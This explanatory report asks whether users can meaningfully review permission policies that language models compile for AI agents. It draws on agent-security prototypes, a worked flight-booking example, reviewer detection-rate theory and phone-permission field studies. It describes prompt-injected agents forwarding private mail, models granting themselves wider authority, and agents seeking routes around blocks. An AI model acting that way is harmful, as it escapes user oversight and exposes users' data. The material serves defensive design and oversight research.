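# Can people meaningfully review machine-generated permission policies before approving them?

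## What a machine-generated permission policy is and what reviewing it requires

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a website, sending an email or paying a bill, and other software carries them out. The model can misread a request or follow instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page or message, an attack called prompt injection. Designers therefore put limits on agents. A permission policy is a set of rules, enforced by software, about which actions an agent may take, on what data and within what bounds.

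A single policy for all customers fits few of them well. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that stops an agent from sending passport details to anyone except recognised airlines. That rule is wrong for a traveller who books through a small specialist agency, and for one who never wants the details shared at all. Policies need to fit the person and the task, but writing them by hand is hard even for security experts. In many recent designs, the user describes a goal in ordinary language, a language model writes the rules, and the user looks at some version of them and approves. A policy that a model writes from a user's goal is a compiled policy.

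That approval may be an informed decision or a reflex. Researchers have seldom tested people on this exact task, so most of the evidence comes from related ones, such as responding to phone permission prompts and consent screens (pages where people let one online service access their account with another).

### From a goal to an enforced rule

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google prototype that covers the whole sequence from generating a policy to enforcing it. A language model receives the user's task, such as replying to urgent work email, along with the documentation of the agent's tools and context the developer trusts, such as the list of email addresses on the machine. It never receives the text of incoming emails, because an attacker could use them to influence the rules. For each tool, the model outputs whether the agent may use it,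 a limit on how, and a sentence explaining the choice. The developer can then show the limits and explanations to the user and ask for approval before the agent starts. After that, ordinary code with no model in it checks every action the agent proposes and blocks any that break the rules.

A compiled policy's rendering is the form in which the user sees it, which can be a summary, a table, a list of examples or the raw rules. Once approved, each rule becomes a standing rule that covers many later actions, whereas a runtime prompt asks the user about one action when the agent is about to take it. Most designs use both. *IronCurtain* (Provos, 2026) presents a research prototype of the same name as a safer kind of personal assistant. Every rule in the prototype ends in "allow", "deny" or "escalate", and an escalated action goes to the user as a runtime prompt. Users can also turn on an automated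 reviewer, a model that decides for them when their own instructions already cover the action.

The strength of this arrangement is that ordinary code enforces the rules, so a fooled agent still cannot break them. But the code enforces a mistaken rule just as firmly. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents an access control framework that guarantees an agent keeps to its permissions, and explicitly assumes that somebody chose the right ones.

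*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a circularity when a model writes the policy that restrains it, because a manipulated prompt could lead the model to grant itself more authority. One remedy in the paper is to propose a readable scope that the user approves, narrows or rejects. This places a "cognitive burden" on the user, and the circularity remains if the user doesn't make the effort to review the scope.

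### How agent designs derive a policy

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 designs that let permissions differ from user to user and sorted them by how each turns the user's input into internal rules.

| How the policy arises | What the user supplies | Designs |
|---|---|---|
| A model predicts it | A request, or context such as earlier choices | 7 |
| A model compiles it | An explicit description of what to permit, in ordinary language | 4 |
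| Fixed rules translate it | Settings that software converts the same way every time | 2 |
| The system uses it exactly as written | The policy itself | 9 |
| The system derives no internal policy | Instructions that never become internal rules | 1 |

The counts add up to 23 because AC4A appears in three rows. Conseca belongs in the first row and IronCurtain in the second. Both kinds count as compiled policies here when the model starts from the user's words. A model does the predicting or compiling in ten of the 21 designs, which is probably a slight undercount. *Progent* (2025) is in the "exactly as written" row, but its paper also includes a prompt for a model to set each tool's permissions from the user's query. The survey is a snapshot from spring 2026, covers mostly preprints, and had one author do most of the sorting. It counts proposals and doesn't measure how many people use each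 kind.

In AC4A, for example, a permission pairs a resource with an action. Users can build one by hand from menus or type a request, such as asking to let the agent see the calendar for July 2026. A model converts the typed request into a formal permission, here the resource Year(2026)::Month(July) with the action "read". Users then "review and optionally modify" the result before it takes effect. A dashboard lists the active permissions as a hierarchy or as sentences, and users can remove any of them at any time.

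AC4A offers four settings for what happens when the agent is blocked. The agent can ask for the permission or look for a way around the block. The system can also have a model work out the missing permission, then either wait for the user to confirm it or grant it without confirmation. Sharma and Grossman call the last setting "YOLO" and say it is not secure.

Sharma and Grossman's main demonstration of AC4A is a flight booking, in which the agent reads a calendar, finds a flight on Expedia and tries to access a credit card in a digital wallet. AC4A blocked the agent at each boundary until somebody granted the matching permission. But Sharma and Grossman created those permissions by hand, and no outside user reviewed anything. The demonstration is good evidence that the enforcement works, but it doesn't show whether a user would have noticed a wrong permission.

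### A flight to Lisbon

Suppose a user gives an agent the goal "Book me a flight to Lisbon for under $400 and email the itinerary to Ana," and a model compiles it into the following policy.

| Action | Decision | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Search for and book flights | Allow | Destination is Lisbon |
| Make a payment | Allow | Amount is under $400 |
| Send email | Allow | Recipient's address is at Ana's company |
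| Read email | Allow | Folder is the inbox |
| Anything else | Deny | |

At a glance this looks reasonable. It has four errors.

The payment rule is wrong because it limits each payment, while the user meant the limit to cover the whole trip. The agent could pay $390 for the ticket and then $120 for a bag and a seat, and both payments would pass. A model might write this rule because it misread the goal, or because the policy language can't express a limit on the total. Conseca's can't, because Conseca checks one action at a time and doesn't track earlier ones. In AC4A even a cap on a single purchase is awkward to write, and Sharma and Grossman leave price comparisons to future work.

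The recipient error lets the agent write to anyone at Ana's company. Conseca's published example has a similar rule. According to its English explanation, the rule restricts replies to people on the user's list of work contacts, but it actually accepts any address at the company's domain. Tsai and Bagdasarian leave it to experts, "perhaps automated", to make sure that explanations and rules agree.

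The policy also lets the agent read every message in the inbox, although the agent needs only the airline's confirmation and Ana's address to send an itinerary. This error and the recipient error are worse together, because an agent that has fallen for a planted instruction could forward private mail to any of Ana's colleagues.

These three errors permit overreach, meaning actions that go beyond what the user's task called for. The passport error instead blocks an action the task may need. If the airline asks for passport details for this booking, the agent can't read them, because no rule allows it and the last line of the table therefore forbids it. Nothing leaks, but the agent stalls halfway or interrupts the user with a runtime prompt that the policy was supposed to make unnecessary. Tsai and Bagdasarian saw the effect of missing permissions in their own trials, where the agent finished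 an average of 12 of 20 tasks under Conseca and 14 with no policy. They attribute the gap to blocked steps, such as creating an empty summary file, that the tasks did not strictly require but that their simple agent got stuck without.

### Two translations, and how each can fail

The model turns the user's goal into rules, and then a template or a model turns the rules into the rendering the user reviews before approving. All four Lisbon errors arise when the model writes the rules, and whether the user has any chance of finding them depends on the rendering.

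Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, tested the first translation on 714 sentences from the written requirements of a health-record system, a course-registration system and a conference system. Their pipeline got 31 sentences wrong, a better result than any of the systems they compared it with. In 18 of the 31, it recorded a stated permission or duty only as a fact about structure (the system contains the list), so no rule granted or required anything. In four, it dropped a condition. The researchers marked the results themselves, with help from a language model, so the exact rate should be treated with some caution. A bigger limitation is that their sentences already state rules, while the Lisbon request states a price and a recipient and leaves the rest to inference. There is no obvious reason to expect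 a model to do as well on that request.

Checking whether rules are well formed catches few rules that cover too much. Habib and colleagues planted 120 such rules, including one that covered a whole patient record when the source sentence mentioned only the patient's identifier. Structural checks from an earlier system caught 11 of them (9.2%). They also tested a back-translation check, which turns each rule into a plain English sentence using a fixed template, then uses a separate model call to judge whether the source sentence states that rule. It caught 109 (90.8%). On the pipeline's own output, this check and a few simple rule checks flagged 75 sentences for human review and caught 26 of the 31 real errors.

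Other designs use models for the same problem. Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026) quotes Provos describing his compile step, in which one model writes the rules, another component generates test cases meant to expose gaps, a verifier compares the rules with the original intent, and a judge revises the rules until they match that intent as closely as it can manage. Provos gives no error rates in the article.

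A back-translation check could miss the payment error in the Lisbon policy. The five errors that Habib and colleagues' check missed were all well-formed rules that stayed close to the wording of their source, and three of them had lost a condition. The payment error is very similar, since "under $400" appears in both the goal and the rule. The check would probably flag the inbox rule, because the user never mentioned reading email, but for the same reason it might flag other permissions that the task needs and the user didn't mention. It cannot flag the passport error, because there is no rule to translate back. Habib and colleagues met this limit too, and added simple checks that look for words such as "can" or "must" in sentences that had produced no permission. Those checks would not catch the passport error either, because the Lisbon request doesn't mention passports.

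So a person still has to look, and what they look at matters a great deal. Consider two renderings of the same faulty policy. The first is a summary that a model wrote from the goal:

> The agent will book a flight to Lisbon for under $400 and email the itinerary to Ana.

The second comes from the rules:

> The agent may book flights to Lisbon, make any number of payments under $400 each, email anyone at Ana's company, and read every message in your inbox. It may do nothing else, so it cannot read your passport details.

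The first is a fluent restatement of the user's request, so it would read the same whatever the rules were. Even a careful user would approve it, because it gives them no way to judge the rules. Conseca's explanations can have a milder form of the same problem, since the model writes them along with the rules and nothing ensures that the two match.

*What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) offers a model for the second kind of rendering, from a different field. Its system turned a spreadsheet user's request into Python code, then turned the code back into an English instruction that matched it step by step. Users never saw the code. In a study with 24 people, this improved their understanding of what the system could do and how to ask for it. The system was meant to teach people to phrase requests, and the findings in the abstract are about that, which is a different skill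 from catching permission errors. The method of generating the English from the code that will run does carry over to permission policies.

A description generated from the rules can still misstate them if a model writes it. Even an accurate description may not mention what the rules leave out. The passport line above is there only because somebody decided to spell out what "anything else" covers, and a rule-by-rule translation would have ended at "nothing else".

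### What would make a review meaningful

Rubber-stamping is approving a policy without the attention or understanding needed to notice an error. A meaningful review mostly requires the user to pay attention to the policy, understand its rules, compare them with what they want, and be able to change them.

Attention is the easiest to record. An experimenter can time how long people look, track their eyes, log whether they open the details, or ask afterwards which rules the policy contained. These measures are all rough, since a long look, for example, may only mean confusion. Testing one policy is also not enough, because people tend to respond less to something they see repeatedly (habituation), and a user who reads the first policy closely may not read the fortieth.

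Testing whether a user understands a policy requires questions with right answers, such as whether the agent could email Ana's manager or spend $700. Software can work out the answers from the rules, and the experimenter can grade the user against them. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) did this with 41 participants who read access policies for computer systems. Understanding a policy also requires knowing what the tools do. For example, one IronCurtain rule lets the agent run a list of local commands in git, the version-control program, including "git_checkout". A reader can see that the rule allows this command without knowing that some uses of it throw away unsaved work.

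Comparison is harder to measure, because it involves the reviewer's wishes as well as the policy. Somebody may understand that the agent can write to anyone at Ana's company and never ask whether they wanted that. Researchers usually give people a goal, show them some policies with planted errors and some without, and measure two rates. The detection rate is the share of faulty policies that reviewers reject or correct, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound policies that they reject. Both are necessary, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. One weakness is difficult to remove, which is that the experimenter chooses the goal, and people may review less carefully (or perhaps more) for an assigned goal than for their own. An alternative is to ask people, before they see any policy, what the agent should do in a dozen concrete cases, and to use their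 answers as the standard.

The last condition, the power to change the rules, depends on the design as much as on the person. If a screen offers only "approve" and "cancel", a user who finds the recipient error must choose between a bad policy and no flight. AC4A lets users edit the policy, but someone who noticed the payment error would have no simple way to enter a $400 total. Users can also reword the goal and have the model compile it again, but they then need to review the new translation. People may also learn only later that a rule was wrong. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 designs clearly let users change or revoke permissions after first setting them, though most of the commercial agents they tried do. To measure this condition, an experimenter can ask people to repair a faulty policy, then run the repaired version against a list of actions whose right outcomes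 are known. This test also catches repairs that introduce new errors.

The share of policies that users approve is the easiest figure to collect, but it measures none of the four. If 20 of 100 policies are faulty, a reviewer who rejects exactly those 20 approves 80%. A reviewer who rejects every fifth policy without reading also approves 80%, but on average rejects only 4 of the faulty policies, along with 16 sound ones. If none of the 100 were faulty, a reviewer with perfect judgement would approve them all, as would one who accepted every policy without reading it.

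An approval count is informative only if someone independently knows which items should have been rejected. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with AI agents, a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran under users' own standing rules. That figure is meaningful only because the researchers had decided beforehand which actions went too far.

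## Theory: how much an approval can tell us

A reviewer's approval is evidence that a policy is sound, and the strength of that evidence depends on three numbers. Two describe the reviewer: the detection rate, h, and the false rejection rate, f. The third, p, is the share of policies that are faulty before anybody looks at them. A faulty policy gets past the reviewer with probability 1 − h and a sound one with probability 1 − f, so the chance that an approved policy is faulty is

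p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose 50 of 1,000 policies are faulty (p = 5%) and reviewers reject 2% of the sound ones. If a reviewer catches 14% of the faulty policies, about 4.4% of the policies they approve are still faulty, compared with about 1.1% for a reviewer who catches 80%.

| Detection rate | Faulty policies approved | Sound policies approved | Chance that an approved policy is faulty | Chance that a rejected policy is faulty |
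|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 43 | 931 | 4.4% | 27% |
| 80% | 10 | 931 | 1.1% | 68% |

Without review, a policy has a 5% chance of containing a fault, so the weaker reviewer's approval barely changes that chance. The weaker reviewer's rejections are much better evidence, but that reviewer rejects only 26 of 1,000 policies.

Equivalently, approval multiplies the odds of a fault by (1 − h)/(1 − f). If h equals f, approval leaves the odds unchanged, however carefully the reviewer seems to read. If f is higher than h, an approved policy is more likely to be faulty than an unreviewed one. This could happen with a user who rejects rules that look unfamiliar and accepts rules that echo their own request. With h at 14% and f at 20%, 5.4% of approved policies would be faulty, which is more than before the review.

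The 5% is an illustration and may be too low. Habib and colleagues' pipeline got about 4% of sentences wrong. If a model had a 4% chance of getting each of five rules wrong, independently, about one policy in five would contain at least one mistake. The chance of a fault would then be 18% after the weaker reviewer's approval and 4.9% after the stronger reviewer's.

### Why people miss rare errors

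The formula treats h as fixed, but people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect, and psychologists have mostly studied it in visual search, where people look for a target among similar objects. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

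Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 positive and 50 negative cases into a hospital's breast screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as a single set, half of them with cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the ordinary workflow than in the single set.

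Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare. People's ability to tell targets from other objects stayed about the same, but the amount of evidence they needed before reporting a target shifted by roughly 1.8 standard deviations. Small studies found bigger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. If policy review works the same way, teaching users to read rules won't be enough, because a user could understand a bad rule and still approve it.

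The effect may be somewhat different when people review policies. The shift was larger when people learned after each trial whether they were right, and someone who approves a policy rarely learns that. Caruso and colleagues also describe sorting tasks in which people without feedback did the opposite and broadened their idea of a target as real ones became rare. Also, someone searching for weapons knows what they look like, while a policy can be wrong in ways the user has never thought of.

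Making people wait before they can answer doesn't remove the effect, so greying out the "approve" button for a few seconds may not remove it either. Adding reviewers can make it worse. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling several people's judgements of images usually reduced errors, but it increased misses when only 10% of the images were targets. This happened because most individuals were already missing those targets, and the pooled answer followed the majority.

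Planted targets work better. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to find a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. The students found more of these rare targets when the researchers mixed 50 extra displays, each containing a T and followed by feedback, into 250 ordinary ones. Their later experiments suggest that this mostly helps with targets that resemble the planted ones. An agent could occasionally show its user a deliberately faulty policy, but practice at spotting recipient errors probably wouldn't help the user notice the missing passport rule.

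### The cost of checking

People also decide how carefully to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong answer, as a choice. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked, and an explanation makes checking more attractive only if it makes checking easier. They tested this with mazes in which an AI, right 80% of the time, named one of four exits. In the first of their five studies, with 340 people, some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted. The highlighting reduced over-reliance on the hardest mazes, which took the most effort to solve alone, but made no clear difference on the easy and medium ones. In another study, higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

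*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the stronger claim that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. It lists 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the others they did not, and in the remaining three the AI's answer and confidence score produced the same gain without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the studies' results were already known.

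One of their thought experiments fits permission policies well. Suppose someone wants to know which of three exits has the shortest path. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the path to the recommended exit won't help much, but drawing all three paths will. Similarly, if a rendering explains that the agent needs the inbox to find Ana's address, the user can see that the rule is sufficient for the task, but not whether a narrower rule would be. Showing the narrower rule next to it would make the two easy to compare.

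In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out how long a person should check an AI's draft. An extra minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance of finding an error in that minute, multiplied by the time saved by catching it, is more than a minute. Let p be the error rate, κ the average time it takes to find an existing error, R the time to repair it, and c the time lost if nobody catches it. If the chance of having missed the error decays exponentially with time spent looking, the best checking time is κ ln(p/p\*), where p\* = κ/(c − R). When p is below p\*, checking takes more time than it saves on average.

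For the Lisbon policy, suppose that κ is two minutes, R is one minute, c is an hour and p is 5%, all made-up numbers. Then p\* is 3.4%, and the best choice is to check for 47 seconds, which catches only 32% of faulty policies. So a low detection rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If an undetected error would lose the user ten hours instead of one, they should check for more than five minutes and would catch 93%.

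If a better rendering halves κ, the user should check slightly longer, for 65 seconds, and would catch 66% of faulty policies. A better model mostly saves time. As long as p stays above p\*, a user who checks for the ideal time wrongly approves 3.4% of all policies, however good the model is.

This depends on the user estimating p correctly. Someone who believes that only 1% of policies are faulty wouldn't check at all, and so would catch no faults. In Lijo's experiment, AI reviewers checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When Lijo told a reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment doesn't show whether people respond to a stated error rate in the same way.

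### One review or many prompts

Suppose a bad standing rule would permit five harmful actions, and the user catches a problem 80% of the time, whether reviewing the rule or answering a runtime prompt. On average, one harmful action gets through either way. With one review of the rule, there is an 80% chance that none of the five actions happens and a 20% chance that all five do. With five separate prompts, if the decisions are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one harmful action gets through, but almost no chance that all five do.

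Whether one review or repeated prompts work better therefore depends on the harm. If a single leak of private mail does most of the damage, one good review is safer. If the damage adds up, as with repeated small payments, the average matters more, and prompts at least give the user a chance to notice halfway and stop the agent.

In practice, the detection rate won't be the same for prompts and rules. Prompts repeat, and habituation can reduce the user's attention. Most prompts also concern harmless actions, which is the condition that produces the low-prevalence effect. On the other hand, a prompt shows an actual recipient and amount, while someone reviewing the rule about Ana's company must imagine emails that nobody has written yet. But a prompt can leave out earlier spending, so a request to pay $120 for a bag and a seat looks reasonable unless the user remembers the $390 ticket.

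*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues against relying on a consent screen at the start, because people also need to be able to step in while the agent is working. It proposes allowing and logging low-risk reads, running software checks on medium-risk operations, and asking the owner again before payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. This seems sensible, but it brings back many of the prompts. Users may also bring them back themselves. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* set 114 of their 140 standing rules to "ask", so the policy settled few decisions in advance.

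### Reviewers who get tired

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews, after which reliability drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. A guard scores each of 125 coding-agent actions for risk, lets the low-scoring ones run automatically and sends the rest to the reviewer. Sending more actions to the reviewer means fewer dangerous ones run automatically, but it also makes the reviewer less reliable.

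With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of dangerous actions through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. The best share to send was also below 100% for capacities of 10 and 50. Turan says that this follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody fitted to real people. The result is useful mainly as a warning that more prompts can make an agent less safe.

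The same thing could happen within one long policy. If reading a rule is as tiring as reviewing an action, a reviewer with a capacity of ten would be only 60% reliable by the thirtieth rule. The order of the rules would then matter, and so would leaving out rules that need no decision. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) poses a more general version of this problem, in which a person can inspect only some stages of an agent's work. The best schedule minimises the effort of inspecting plus the loss from work that doesn't match what the person wanted.

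### Preferences that are not settled

So far, we have assumed that every policy is either faulty or sound. The payment rule is clearly faulty because it breaks a limit that the user stated. The inbox rule is harder to classify because many people have probably never considered whether an assistant should read all their mail to find one address. If they have no view, it's unclear what the rule is supposed to match, and p and h are not well defined for errors of this kind.

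There is some evidence that this problem is real. Across three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people checking a computer-using agent's work had subjective, changing criteria for a correct result. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three different roles, and it rated 87 safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and 45 as the "cautious" one. The roles are only a stand-in for people, but they show how much a judgment of safety can depend on a person's appetite for risk.

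The usual reply is that people can judge concrete cases even when they have no general rule. A user who has never thought about recipient limits can probably say immediately whether the agent may send the itinerary to Ana's manager. Software can run a dozen such cases through the policy and show what would happen, so the user doesn't have to state a complete set of preferences.

This is a good reply, but somebody has to choose the cases, and the passport error will only appear if one of them involves a passport. People's judgements of concrete cases also change. In the standing-rules experiment, participants first said how they wanted an assistant to handle certain actions. For those who then approved every action individually, the outcomes matched their earlier answers about 75% of the time. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, since they had more context for the later decision.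 Either way, an earlier answer is an imperfect standard for judging a policy.

### Finding the values of h, f and p

Theory can't supply the real values of h, f and p, and reviewers can't reliably report their own detection rate either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but not the ones that would have exposed the defect.

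*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors among the approvals and counting how many the reviewers catch. This measures h only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that planting errors may also raise h, because it makes errors seem more common. The measured rate could therefore overestimate how many errors a user would catch if none were planted.

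Somebody other than the user has to audit compiled policies to measure p, and showing that p is low takes many audits. Lijo gives the standard calculation for a run of audits that finds no errors. An auditor needs 59 clean policies in a row to be 95% confident that no more than 5% are faulty, and about 300 to be equally confident that no more than 1% are. Those policies have to come from the same kind of goal and the same model, so the count would probably have to start again after a model update.

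## Field studies of phone permission prompts and account consent screens

Phone users were approving permissions long before AI agents existed, and researchers have observed them doing so on their own phones, with their own apps. Early versions of Android come closest to a compiled policy. Before installing an app, the user saw a list of what it could do and either accepted the whole list or cancelled. Each line was a standing rule that the operating system enforced. Later versions replaced the list with runtime prompts, so this research covers both arrangements that agent designers now choose between.

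A user may never look at a permission, may misunderstand it, or may understand it but have no acceptable option, such as when they object to one permission but must accept or refuse them all. Clearer wording helps only with misunderstanding.

### The list that few people read

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users about what they had looked at before their last installation. Only 17.5% ticked "permissions". People often overstate their concern about security, so the researchers also met 25 users in a coffee shop, introducing themselves as computer science students. They asked each user to find and install a coupons app on their own phone while thinking aloud. The researchers did not mention permissions unless the participant did.

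Of the 24 participants with usable results, four looked at the list. Ten more knew it existed but didn't look. The other ten didn't know that the page listed permissions, and two of them thought it contained legal terms. Three of the people who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. One woman had worried about apps that wanted her location, but stopped worrying because so many asked for it, which sounds like habituation.

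Only about 17% of these participants looked at the permission list, so the rest could not have caught an outrageous request from one of the coupon apps by reading, however well they understood permissions. The sample was small, and plausible values range from 5% to 37%, but the survey figure was almost the same.

People who did read the permissions often misunderstood them. In the survey, 302 people each answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows. Eight people got all three right, and the average score was 21%. People who said they had looked at permissions scored 30%, against 19% for the others. Those who had owned an Android phone for longer did not score higher.

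Part of the trouble was Android's layout, which put permissions in smaller text under large, simple headings. The permission to place phone calls came under "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card, while 30 recognised that it allowed phone calls. In the interviews, 29% of participants' explanations were too broad, and the headings accounted for all but three of those. Users could tap a permission for a longer explanation, but the researchers saw nobody read one. If a compiled policy shows "Send email" and keeps the recipient rule behind a tap, most users probably won't see the rule.

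After going through the permissions of an app each participant used, the interviewers also asked whether the app could send text messages without the participant's knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, which was no better than guessing. In 21 cases the app lacked the permission, but 11 of those participants thought it could send texts anyway, usually because some other permission sounded related. One of the 11, who had done some Android programming, didn't know whether texting had its own permission, so he supposed that another one covered it. Felt and colleagues concluded that users can't tell which permissions are missing from a list unless they know which others could have been on it.

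The Lisbon policy has a similar problem because it lacks a passport rule, but unlike Android's list, it ends by forbidding everything it doesn't mention.

### Permissions that don't say when

A list shown at installation also leaves out when an app will use its permissions. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their main phones for a week. The phones logged about 27 million app requests for permission-protected resources, more than 100,000 per person per day. Three quarters of the requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running.

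The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app made a sensitive request, such as one for the user's location or text messages. At the end of the week, participants looked at their screenshots, learned what the app had requested, and said whether they would have blocked the request. They would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. All of these apps had already been authorised through the installation list. In 79 of the 149 cases, the participant thought the app didn't need the access to function.

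Participants often couldn't identify the request until the researchers told them what it was. Given only the screenshot and five possible answers, they picked the right request 44% of the time when it was one they would allow and 24% of the time when it was one they would block. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The 35% is better read as a measure of how often a standing permission allowed something the user, on reflection, didn't want than as a measure of how many permissions were faulty. Saying "block" a week later had no consequences for participants, whereas withholding or faking users' data broke features in a third of the apps tested in an earlier experiment that Wijesekera and colleagues cite. Participants may also have been wrong about what an app needed, as the researchers acknowledge.

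The result most relevant to standing rules is that participants who judged two requests by the same app to use the same permission gave the same answer only 51.3% of the time. Someone who blocked 35% of requests at random would give matching answers about 55% of the time, so the first answer did not help predict the second. But when the researchers also separated requests by whether the user could tell that the app was running, agreement rose to 83.5%.

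So participants' wishes were fairly regular, but the permission was too coarse to express them. It lacked a condition, as did several of the rules that Habib and colleagues' pipeline got wrong. The Lisbon user may be happy for the agent to read mail while it books the flight, but not a month later. The inbox rule allows both, and a user who approves it is probably thinking only of the first.

Asking every time would be unworkable, because apps requested the sensitive permissions alone 213 times per hour per person. Wijesekera and colleagues propose asking once for each combination of app, permission and whether the app is visible, which would have meant an average of 34 prompts per person over the week.

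### Prompts during use

Apple's phones already asked for permission when an app first requested certain data, before Android adopted runtime prompts in version 6.0. People approve most of these prompts. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 people for six weeks and found that they accepted 84% of requests.

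Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android*, found almost the same refusal rate in a much larger group of 1,719 people in ten countries and regions. For 30 days, an app on participants' phones recorded their permission decisions and sometimes asked about a decision immediately afterwards. They refused 16.7% of about 36,000 requests, including 30% of those for the microphone and 12% of those for storage. Participants had clicked on an advertisement and agreed to let an app monitor them for $10, so the sample probably leaves out the most cautious users.

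Participants' answers to the questions that followed each decision are more informative than the overall approval rate. Participants refused 26.9% of the requests they had not expected and 12.2% of those they had, which is good evidence that many people respond to what a prompt asks for. But they still approved 73% of the unexpected requests, which made up 28% of all requests in these surveys. About one decision in five was therefore an approval of a request the user had not expected.

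Some of those approvals were surely sensible, since a person can be surprised by a request and then see the point of it. A low refusal rate may also reflect care taken in choosing apps. Among the 1,027 participants with more than ten decisions, 296 had high scores on a privacy questionnaire and still refused fewer requests than average. Cao and colleagues suggest that some of these people choose their apps carefully and understand what the apps need. The evidence for this is modest. People with high privacy scores expected 75% of the requests they received, compared with 69% for the others.

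People were much worse at predicting requests when they installed an app. Depending on the permission, only 7% to 20% of their answers were correct predictions, and the usual mistake was to expect a permission that the app never requested. In a quarter of the cases with answers from both times, the user had not foreseen the request at installation but was not surprised when it arrived. A user reviewing a compiled policy before the agent starts is in the same position as someone installing an app, because they have to judge what the task requires before they have seen any of it.

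People still misunderstood permissions when phones asked for them at the moment of use. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, recommend that phone systems tell users more about permissions. According to UC San Diego's *Navigating Permissions*, a summary of the same research, the team examined users' permission settings, surveyed how well users understood them, and explored several common misconceptions.

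### Reasons that make people say yes

An app can display its reason for requesting a permission before the phone shows its prompt. In Cao and colleagues' data, people refused 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those without. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for the person, the app and the type of permission.

This comparison leaves out some refusals of explained requests. Many apps show the explanation on their own screen with a "Not now" button. If the user presses it, the app may never trigger the phone's prompt, and the refusal isn't counted. Cao and colleagues found 540 such refusals in English alone, compared with 1,804 explanations that led to a recorded decision. They excluded the 540 because only 15% of the apps gave explanations, but those are the apps at issue here. Including them would raise the refusal rate for explained requests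 from 7.1% to roughly 28%, which is higher than the rate for unexplained ones. This calculation is crude, partly because one person may have dismissed the same screen several times, but it casts doubt on the claim that explanations halve refusals.

*Explanation Beats Context* (2021), which compared different ways of asking, provides better evidence that reasons matter. In an online study with 473 participants, Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues examined when an app should ask for a permission and whether it should give a reason. They found that reasons had a stronger effect when the app gave them upfront, and that the timing of the request mattered less when there was a reason. Decisions also varied with the individual, so no single way of asking suited everybody.

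The reasons developers give for permission requests can change people's decisions without improving them, and developers can phrase these reasons as they like. *The Power of Words* (2025) collected 720 sentences giving such reasons from top apps on Google Play, catalogued their phrasings, and tested how combinations of phrasings affected the decisions of 960 people. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant proportion of the purposes developers stated were incorrect.

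If giving a reason makes people more willing to approve both sound and faulty requests, it lowers both the false rejection rate and the detection rate. A fluent reason is most harmful when it describes a narrower rule than the software enforces, as in Conseca's published example, because the user then has no cause to check further.

### Understanding without a choice

Felt and colleagues' interviews show how few people get through every stage of a review.

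| Participants who | Number |
|---|---|
| Looked at the list while installing the coupons app | 4 of 24 |
| Looked at it then, or knew of it from earlier installations | 14 of 24 |
| Correctly explained at least 70% of the permissions of an app they used | 6 of 25 |
| Gave details of an app they had turned down because of its permissions | 5 of 25 |
| Knew of the list, understood it and had acted on it | 2 of 25 |

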